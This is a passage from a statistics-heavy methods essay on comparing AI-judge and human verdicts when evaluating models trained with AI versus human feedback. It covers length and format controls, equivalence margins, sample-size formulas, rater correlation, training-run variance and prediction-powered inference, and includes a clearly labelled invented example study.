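A study can catch this only if it includes some questions whose answers the researchers know and the raters don't. For each policy, it should report the share of wrong answers that people accept and the share that each judge accepts. Open-ended tasks often contain suitable facts, such as the price in the computer post or a drug's maximum dose in a medical conversation. These questions can only supplement the preference judgements, because they can't test whether a story is moving or advice is kind, and the trained policy may behave differently on questions with definite answers.

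### When to remove length and format

Both kinds of feedback training often change how long answers are, and adjusting for length lowered Lee and colleagues' win rates for summaries considerably. A study of the human-metric gap should still report the unadjusted result first. People and judges read the same answers, so if a judge rewards length more than people do, that difference is part of the gap. Adjusting for length first could hide it.

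Adjusting for length afterwards helps explain the gap. Suppose the AI-feedback policy writes answers 20% longer than the baseline's. If each extra 10% of length raises the win rate by 5 points with people and 8 points with the judge, length accounts for about 6 points of the gap. Length doesn't always have such an effect. In Bansal and colleagues' data, where answers were limited to 128 tokens (roughly 100 words), both people and GPT-3.5 preferred answers that were about as long as the ones they rejected.

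Extra length is part of an answer's quality when it carries a relevant fact, a needed warning or a clearer explanation, but it is a nuisance when it adds nothing a reader can use or exceeds a limit the prompt set. Average length can't separate these cases. To separate them, an editor who doesn't know which model wrote an answer can shorten it while keeping every fact, and new raters can compare the short version with the original's opponent. If the answer still wins as often, its content was responsible. If it loses its lead, the original raters were responding to length or to the fuller explanation, and their comments may show which.

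Matching answers by length is an easier way to control for it. Bamberger and colleagues compared each argument with one from another method whose length was within five characters, using each comparison argument only once. This avoids assuming a particular relationship between length and preference. But if one policy almost always writes more, few of its answers will have a match, and those that do may be unusual. Limiting length during training, as Goel and colleagues did, avoids this problem but changes the policy being studied.

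The same reasoning applies to formatting, since headings and lists help a reader follow a ten-step repair but get in the way in a condolence letter. Researchers can show part of the sample to both people and automatic judges as plain text. If removing the formatting lowers the model's win rate much more with the judge than with people, the judge was overrating the formatting.

### Checklist

Researchers can settle these points before collecting any judgements, and readers can look for them in a published study's methods.

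- **Claim:** Say whose preferences count and why these raters represent them.
- **Metrics:** Score the same answers with the training judge, a judge from another model family and a measure that doesn't depend on a language model's opinion.
- **Question:** Give people and judges the same instructions, source material, answer format, tie option and access to facts. If the judge has a rubric, test people with and without it.
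- **Format:** Choose ratings or direct comparisons for the main result, and repeat a subset in the other format.
- **Blinding:** Hide the model, training step and automatic scores. Randomise the order for people and run the judge in both orders.
- **Validation:** Compare each judge with people on the baseline's outputs and on each trained policy's outputs. Publish agreement between people alongside, and count how many disagreements favour each model.
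- **Stability:** Show some pairs to the same raters again with the order reversed, and say how often their choices change.
- **Correctness:** Include questions with known answers, and report how many wrong answers people and judges accept from each policy.
- **Length and format:** Publish the unadjusted gap first, then show how much of it remains after matching, editing or removing formatting.
- **Records:** Release the instructions, the answers and every individual verdict, including ties, so that others can recalculate the gap.

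## How large a difference matters and how many judgements detect it

With enough judgements, a study can detect almost any gap between people and an automatic judge. About 110,000 prompts would reveal a gap of half a point, which no developer would act on. With 50 prompts, a study could measure a gap of 15 points and still not rule out chance. Researchers therefore have to decide in advance how large a gap would matter, then collect enough judgements to detect a gap of that size.

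### Five standards for a gap that matters

A reversal, in which the judge prefers one model and people prefer the other, matters most directly to a developer who has to pick one of them. Whether a gap between the judge's and people's win rates produces a reversal depends on how close the models are. Win rates of 51% with the judge and 49% with people reverse the order with a gap of only 2 points. In the short-story study, the win rates were 98% with the judge and 55% with readers, so the order stayed the same despite a gap of 43 points. Proving a reversal takes many comparisons when people are almost evenly split. For example, it takes about 19,600 to show that a win rate of 49% is below 50%.

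An equivalence margin instead sets a fixed size, such as 5 percentage points, below which a gap is too small to matter. A study can then conclude that no meaningful gap exists, rather than only that it failed to find one. But someone has to choose the margin, and a 5-point gap means different things at different win rates. The Elo difference that corresponds to a win rate $W$ is $400\log_{10}\frac{W}{1-W}$, so going from 50% to 55% adds about 35 Elo points and going from 90% to 95% adds about 130.

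Another option is to measure how much two panels of people differ and call the judge's gap meaningful only if it is larger. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) takes a similar approach, setting the margin at a fraction, such as 0.5 or 0.8, of the natural variability among human annotators. A judge that differs from people no more than they differ from one another is hard to object to, but careless raters or small panels make this standard lenient. Suppose two panels have the same true win rate but disagree on 30% of pairs. Their measured win rates could differ by chance by up to 11 points on 100 prompts, and by about 3 on 1,100. Almost any judge would pass if the standard were 11 points. The useful figure is the difference that remains between two kinds of rater, such as crowdworkers and specialists, in a large sample.

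A gap that grows with the amount of training is good evidence that training caused it, provided that researchers have ruled out random error. Random error creates a spurious gap that also widens as the trained model pulls ahead. Growth doesn't show whether the gap is large enough to matter, since a gap may grow steadily and level off at 2 points.

Finally, researchers can look for a change in an outcome, such as the share of wrong answers that people accept. This comes closest to measuring actual harm and can reveal a problem even when the gap is zero, but it requires many questions with known answers. Detecting a rise in that share from 30% to 40% takes about 360 wrong answers from each model. If 40% of a model's answers are wrong, raters would have to read about 900 answers per model.

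An equivalence margin is the best main standard for comparing the two kinds of feedback, because it works at any win rate and lets a study conclude either that they differ or that they are equivalent. Studies should also use the outcome measure wherever a wrong answer could hurt someone. Reversals are worth reporting, but a study that looks only for them will miss large gaps.

### Choosing the margin

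A margin is easiest to defend when it is based on a decision. Suppose a developer will switch to cheap AI labels if people prefer the resulting model over one trained on human labels for at least 45% of prompts. If a judge reports an even split, it could be overrating the model by up to 5 points without changing the decision, so the margin is 5 points.

Medical researchers often base the margin on what patients notice. *Making 'null effects' informative* gives the example of back pain, which patients rate by marking a 100 mm line. They don't describe themselves as "slightly better" when the difference is below 9 mm. A comparable study of language models could let people use two models for a week each and find the win rate at which most notice that one is better.

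Studies of language models have mostly chosen their margins by rougher arguments. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) sets a margin of 5 percentage points and repeats the test at 3 and 7. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) allows 3 points on a 100-point scale, because that is about a fifth of the scores' standard deviation and less than the typical difference between raters. *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) suggests a margin of one percentage point for testing whether an effect estimated from a model's responses equals the effect estimated from people's. Testing the difference between two models' human-metric gaps at that margin would take about 60,000 prompts per model.

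In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) audited 16 published claims that a compressed model (one stored with less precise numbers to save memory) performs as well as the original. None of the claims came with a numerical margin stated in advance.

Readers can apply their own standard if a study reports the smallest margin within which two systems are equivalent. *Generating Workflow DAGs from Natural Language with Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2026) does this for 635 paired items. One of its systems was equivalent to GPT-5.2 within the 5-point margin set in advance. It was equivalent to Claude Opus 4.6 only within 7 points, so the paper claims near-parity with Opus.

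### Why "not significantly different" doesn't mean equal

Small studies tend to miss real differences between models and to exaggerate the ones they detect. Suppose people truly prefer model A to model B on 55% of prompts, and a study collects 100 comparisons. Even if the models were evenly matched, chance alone would move the result by up to 10 points either way, so the study will find no significant difference more than four times in five. If it does find one, the measured win rate will be at least 60%, which overstates A's lead.

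Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, found that 108 articles in one psychology journal used the words "no effect", almost always because a result was not significant. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* suggests that researchers keep reading non-significant results this way despite repeated warnings because they often need to show that an effect is negligible, and the usual test can't show that.

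An equivalence test can show that a difference is smaller than a chosen margin, here 5 points in either direction. It reverses the usual burden of proof by starting from the assumption that the difference is at least as large as the margin. The researcher then runs two one-sided tests, one to reject a difference of +5 points or more and one to reject a difference of −5 points or less. If both succeed at the 5% level, the researcher can conclude that the difference is smaller than the margin. In practice, the researcher calculates a 90% confidence interval and checks that all of it lies between −5 and +5 points. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test leaves 5% on its own side.

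A difference can be significant or not, and equivalent or not, so Lakens describes four possible results. The table gives an example of each for a win rate with a margin of 5 points around 50%.

| Result of the study | 95% interval (is it different from 50%?) | 90% interval (is it within 45–55%?) | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% of 2,000 comparisons | 48.8–53.2% | 49.2–52.8% | Equivalent |
| 53% of 5,000 | 51.6–54.4% | 51.8–54.2% | Different, but too little to matter |
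| 56% of 2,000 | 53.8–58.2% | 54.2–57.8% | Different, and possibly by enough to matter |
| 52% of 200 | 45.1–58.9% | 46.2–57.8% | Undecided |

Researchers often report the last kind of result as equality. The second kind sounds contradictory but is common in large studies. *NOLLI* (2026), which compares models on English and Korean versions of the same puzzles, detected differences between the languages for four models. The differences were at most 4.8 points, within the 10-point margin, so the paper calls the two versions "statistically distinguishable, practically equivalent". With a 5-point margin, the largest difference would probably have failed the equivalence test.

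The conclusion of a human evaluation can depend on the chosen margin. *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) compared people's ratings of a small model trained by reinforcement learning with their ratings of GPT-4o mini on a 5-point scale. The 90% interval for the difference ran from 0.002 to 0.229, which fits within the paper's margin of 0.25 but would not have fitted within 0.20. The paper justifies 0.25 by noting that a common rule of thumb, half a standard deviation, would have allowed 0.44.

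### The number of judgements

The same formula gives all the sample sizes in this section. To find a difference of size $\delta$, a study needs about

$$n = \frac{(z_1+z_2)^2\,v}{\delta^2}$$

comparisons, where $v$ is the variance of a single result and $z_1$ and $z_2$ set the risks of error. For an ordinary test, $z_1 = 1.96$ limits false alarms to 5% and $z_2 = 0.84$ gives an 80% chance, or power, of detecting a real difference. A single preference near an even split has a variance of $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$. Detecting a win rate of 55% against 50% therefore takes $2.80^2 \times 0.25/0.05^2 = 784$ independent comparisons.

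An equivalence test consists of two one-sided tests, so $z_1$ is 1.645. Both must succeed, so for an 80% chance overall, each can have only a 10% chance of failing, which makes $z_2$ 1.28. Showing that a win rate lies within 5 points of 50% then takes about 860 comparisons if the models are equal. Singh's tables use 0.84 instead of 1.28, which gives each test an 80% chance of success but only a 60% chance that both succeed. In his main example, two compressed models disagree on 17.7% of questions and the margin is 2 points. His formula gives 2,730 questions, but an 80% chance that both tests succeed would take about 3,780.

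The human-metric gap is the average of a score given to each prompt: +1 if only the judge prefers the trained model, −1 if only people do, and 0 if they agree. The variance of these scores is the share of prompts on which the judge and people disagree, minus the squared gap, which is usually small enough to ignore. At 35% disagreement, detecting a 5-point gap takes $2.80^2 \times 0.35/0.05^2$, or about 1,100 prompts. If people and the judge read different prompts, the study would need about 1,570 prompts for each. Having both read the same answers therefore saves work and makes the comparison fairer.

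A disagreement rate of about 35% between a judge model and people is realistic. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 agreed with people on 68% of Chatbot Arena comparisons involving an older GPT-4 model. In the short-story study, the judge agreed with readers 65% of the time.

Comparing two models' gaps is harder than estimating one gap, because the errors of both estimates add up. If the two models are tested on separate prompts, the study needs twice as many prompts for each model to reach the same precision.

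| What the study has to show, with 80% power | Prompts needed |
|---|---|
| A win rate of 55% differs from 50% | 784 |
| A win rate is within 5 points of 50% | 860 |
| A 5-point human-metric gap is not zero | 1,100 |
| A human-metric gap is within 5 points of zero | 1,200 |
| Two models' gaps differ by 5 points | 2,200 for each model |
| Two models' gaps are within 5 points of each other | 2,400 for each model |

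Halving the difference quadruples these numbers. The equivalence figures assume that the true difference is exactly zero. If the true gap is 2 points and the margin is 5, the gap is only 3 points inside the margin, and the test needs about 2,400 prompts instead of 1,200.

Using the same prompts for both models should reduce the number needed. If the judge underrates the baseline's answer to one prompt, it will overrate both trained models on that prompt, and the error cancels when the researcher subtracts one gap from the other. If the two models' scores correlate at 0.3 across prompts, 1,540 shared prompts give the same precision as 2,200 separate ones per model. Comparing the AI-feedback and human-feedback models directly takes even fewer prompts, about 1,100 to detect a 5-point gap between the judge and people, because any feature that both models share cancels within each pair. However,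 this comparison can't show how either model compares with the baseline.

### Several votes from the same rater or on the same prompt

These numbers assume that every judgement is independent. Three people who read the same pair of answers are not three independent sources, since a pair with an obvious winner will win all three votes. If the votes of any two raters correlate at $\rho$, then $k$ raters are worth

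$$\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Three raters with a correlation of 0.4, the lower end of what the agreement in the study by Lee and colleagues implies, are worth $3/1.8 = 1.7$. With 3,300 votes to spend, it is better to have 3,300 prompts read once than 1,100 read three times, which would be worth only about 1,830 independent votes.

This arithmetic limits what we can conclude from the even split between AI and human feedback in that study. A win rate based on one vote for each of the roughly 2,000 rating instances would have a margin of error of about 2.2 percentage points. Only some of those instances compared AI feedback with human feedback, so the real margin was larger.

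Suppose each direct comparison used 500 instances. For summaries, where the result was 50%, the 90% interval would run from 46.3% to 53.7%, so the two policies would be equivalent within 5 points. For helpful dialogue, where the result was 52%, the interval would run from 48.3% to 55.7%, which is too wide to show equivalence within that margin. If the researchers averaged all three raters' votes, the dialogue interval would shrink to 49.1–54.9%, just narrow enough to show equivalence. The paper doesn't report the number of instances per comparison, so it's unclear which of these applies.

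A second problem arises when annotators judge many prompts, because each annotator's habits affect all of their votes. *How to Evaluate a Summarizer* (2021) measured this effect in simulations based on the variation among 60 real annotators. The simulated summarisers were equally good, so a test at the 5% level should have found a difference 5% of the time. When the same three annotators judged all 100 documents, standard tests found a difference in about 40% of trials. If the analysis treats those 300 votes as independent, a preference that the three annotators happen to share looks like strong evidence.

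A model with random effects deals with both problems. In its simplest form,

$$\operatorname{logit} P(\text{rater } a \text{ prefers the trained model on prompt } i) = \beta_0 + u_i + v_a,$$

where the logit is the logarithm of the odds. The constant $\beta_0$ reflects the overall preference, $u_i$ is how far prompt $i$ departs from it, and $v_a$ is how far rater $a$ does. The model treats the prompts and raters as samples from larger populations and estimates how much each group varies. Its interval for $\beta_0$ therefore allows for the other prompts and other raters that the study might have used.

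The short-story study fitted this model and found that votes varied more between readers than between pairs in 12 of 18 analyses. When the researchers allowed only for the choice of pairs, by recalculating the result on thousands of random resamples of them, GPT-5 led GPT-4o at least 99.9% of the time. Its lead was no longer significant once they also allowed for the choice of readers, so seven other readers might not have favoured GPT-5 as these seven did.

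Reducing the error caused by differences between raters takes more raters, not more prompts. Suppose the win rates that individual raters give a model have a standard deviation of 8 percentage points. With five raters, this variation alone gives the average win rate a standard error of $8/\sqrt{5} = 3.6$ points. With 50 raters, it is 1.1 points. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) surveyed human evaluations from a 2019 conference and found that 69% used 100 items or fewer and most collected three ratings per item. Its simulations suggest that this design reliably detects only differences of at least a fifth of the rating scale.

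*How to Evaluate a Summarizer* also found that, for a fixed number of votes, giving each annotator different documents yields more statistical power than having several annotators read the same ones. A study of the gap between people and metrics can't do this for every document, because estimating how often people err requires several readings of the same document. A reasonable compromise is to assign one rater to each of most prompts and three to each prompt in a random subset of perhaps 200.

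Such a study can be useful even when agreement between raters is low. In the summary experiment, Krippendorff's alpha for coherence ratings was only 0.22. But when the researchers split the votes into halves that shared neither annotators nor documents, the five systems' scores in the two halves correlated at 0.96. Averaging over many people removes much of the disagreement, although the five systems also differed more in quality than two well-trained policies are likely to.

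Five answers from an AI judge about the same pair aren't independent, and treating them as if they were makes the standard error too small, according to *evalci* (2026), a program for comparing models. The usual standard error also leaves out the uncertainty that comes from the choice of judge and the wording of its prompt. In two applications, *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) found that the usual standard errors were 53–70% smaller than ones that included this uncertainty. More data makes the problem worse, because the interval narrows around a value that a different wording would have changed. The standard error needs to include this uncertainty unless the claim is only about one judge with one prompt.

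A study of the gap could also test its whole procedure on a case where the answer is known. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) compares two samples from the same model. Similarly, the study could mix in pairs whose answers both come from the baseline and label one answer in each pair "trained" at random. People and the judge should each choose that answer about half the time, and a clear departure from half would point to a fault in the randomisation or the analysis.

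### Repeated training runs

These calculations apply only to the models the raters saw. A claim about AI feedback as a method must also hold for models trained the same way with other random seeds. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) trained two language-model designs with two seeds each and compared how well the models predicted text. For one design, the two models differed significantly even though only the seed had changed. A significant difference between two trained models is therefore weak evidence of a difference between two methods.

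Singh found something similar when he compared two compression methods that each use a random sample of text to adjust the compressed model. In five of eight comparisons, drawing a new sample changed which method scored higher. The gap between human and metric judgements may vary less than these scores.

If each policy's gap varies between runs with a standard deviation of 3 points, then with one run of each kind, the difference between the gaps has a standard error of $3\sqrt{2} = 4.2$ points from this variation alone. Sampling error from 2,200 prompts per kind raises it to 4.6, so the study could reliably detect only differences of about 13 points or more. If the researchers train five policies of each kind and divide that kind's 2,200 prompts among them, the standard error falls to 2.6 and the detectable difference to about 7. This requires five times as much training but no additional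 reading by the raters.

With so few runs, the normal multiplier of 1.96 is too small. It should be about 2.8 for three runs of each kind and about 2.3 for five. A simple and safe analysis is to calculate one gap per run and compare the two sets of gaps with an ordinary *t*-test, which applies these multipliers.

### An invented study, from votes to verdict

Suppose researchers compare an AI-feedback model with a human-feedback model on 1,100 prompts. They decide in advance to compare the 95% interval with a margin of 5 points. A held-out judge picks the AI-feedback model on 627 prompts, and people pick it on 539. The two disagree on 386 prompts. Only the judge picks the AI-feedback model on 237 of these, and only the people pick it on the other 149.

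| Quantity | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's win rate for the AI-feedback model | 57% | 54.1–59.9% |
| People's win rate for the AI-feedback model | 49% | 46.0–52.0% |
| Human-metric gap | 8 points | 4.5–11.5 points |

The interval for the gap excludes zero, so the gap is real for these two models. It also includes the 5-point margin, so the study has not shown that the gap is larger than that. A 90% interval would run from 5.1 to 10.9 points, just above the margin, so a researcher who chose the interval after seeing the data could report either conclusion. Showing reliably that a gap of 8 points exceeds 5 would take about 3,000 prompts.

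Even if people make more random mistakes than the judge, that probably doesn't fully explain the gap between their results. With the error rates used in the earlier examples, 5% for the judge and 25% for people, people's result should be $0.5/0.9$ times as far from 50% as the judge's. The judge's 7-point lead over 50% would shrink to 3.9 points, so people should have reported about 54%. They reported 49%, and the upper end of their interval is 52%.

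The disagreement rate allows a stricter check that doesn't require knowing the error rates. If errors are random and independent, then $(1-2e_{\text{people}})(1-2e_{\text{judge}}) = 1-2d$, where each $e$ is an error rate and $d$ is the share of prompts on which people and the judge disagree. With $d = 0.35$ the product is 0.3, so people's result must be at least 0.3 times as far from 50% as the judge's. Even if the judge never erred, people should report at least 52.1%. The observed 49% is 3.1 points lower, which only just exceeds the margin of error of 2.8 points, so random error alone is an unlikely explanation but can't be ruled out.

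The study also hasn't shown a reversal, in which people and the judge favour different models. The judge's choices clearly favour the AI-feedback model, but the interval for people's choices includes values on both sides of 50%, so people may not prefer the other model.

So far the calculation has treated all the votes as independent. If raters' personal win rates have a standard deviation of 8 points, the interval for the gap depends on how the 1,100 human votes are divided among raters, even when the headline figures are the same. With 110 raters reading ten prompts each, the interval widens slightly, to 4.3–11.7 points. With five raters reading 220 prompts each, it widens to 0.2–15.8 points, and an allowance for having so few raters would make it include zero.

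In this invented study, the researchers trained each model only once. If chance in each training run moves the gap by 3 points, as in the example above, even the interval with 110 raters widens to roughly −1 to 17. The researchers can therefore conclude that this judge overrates this AI-feedback model relative to people, by an amount that may or may not matter, but they can't attribute the gap to AI feedback in general.

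### Correcting a large automatic sample with a small human one

Human votes are expensive, but a method called prediction-powered inference can sometimes reduce the number needed. An automatic judge scores a large set of prompts, people score a random sample of them, and comparing the two sets of scores on that sample shows how much to correct the judge's overall figure. *Bayesian Prediction-Powered Inference* (2024) illustrates the need for this with a question-answering system whose answers people accept 73% of the time. From 100 human labels alone, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 65% to 82%.

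The estimate of people's win rate is

$$\hat W_{\text{people}} = \bar Y_{\text{sample}} + \lambda\,\big(\bar J_{\text{all}} - \bar J_{\text{sample}}\big),$$

where $\bar Y$ is the average human verdict, $\bar J$ is the judge's average, and $\lambda$ is the weight that the judge receives. Suppose people favour the trained model on 50% of 300 sampled prompts. The judge favours it on 58% of the same 300 and on 57% of all 10,000. The sample was evidently one point kinder to the model than the full set, at least in the judge's view. With $\lambda = 1$, the estimate drops by that full point to 49%, and with $\lambda = 0.3$ it drops to 49.7%.

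A judge's bias cancels here because it raises both of the judge's averages equally. An erratic judge adds noise, which can be reduced by lowering $\lambda$. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) chooses the weights to reduce the variance of its rankings, and a weight of zero gives the human-only estimate.

With the best weight and a very large automatic sample, the method saves a share of the human labels equal to the squared correlation between the judge's verdicts and people's. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) recommends a squared correlation of at least 0.4 and considers a judge below 0.2 too poor to use. For verdicts that split about evenly, those thresholds correspond to agreement with people on about 82% and 72% of pairs. The judge in the invented study agrees on 65%, which gives a squared correlation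 of about 0.09, so it would save only about 9% of the human votes. GPT-5.2's 68% agreement on Chatbot Arena would also be below both thresholds.

Estimating the gap is different because it depends on the judge's own win rate as well as people's. More scores from the judge can therefore help measure the gap, even if the judge is too poor to replace people. In the invented study, some of the uncertainty about the gap came from measuring the judge on only 1,100 prompts. If the judge scored another 10,000 prompts of the same kind and again gave 57%, the researchers could combine that figure with the corrected human estimate. For independent votes, the interval would narrow from 4.5–11.5 points to about 5.1–10.9 and lie entirely above the margin, with no extra human votes. With 110 raters, it would be about 4.8–11.2, with its lower end just below the margin.

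Arawjo warns against the common alternative of reporting high agreement between a judge and people and then running significance tests on the judge's raw scores. In his simulations this produced too many false positives, and for many measures of agreement the risk was highest when agreement was almost perfect. His software does not calculate corrected results from fewer than 15 human labels, the minimum for the statistics to work properly, but detecting a gap of 5 points takes far more than 15.

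People can label a sample weighted towards the items that a model judge is likely to get wrong. *Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?* (2024) has the judge state its confidence in each label and uses that confidence to set each item's chance of selection. Each human label is weighted by the inverse of that chance, so a label from an item with a 10% chance counts ten times as much as one from an item that was certain to be selected. The estimate remains unbiased even if the judge's stated confidence doesn't predict its errors. Every item needs some chance of selection, because a judge can be confidently wrong about the kind of answer that training on its verdicts encouraged.
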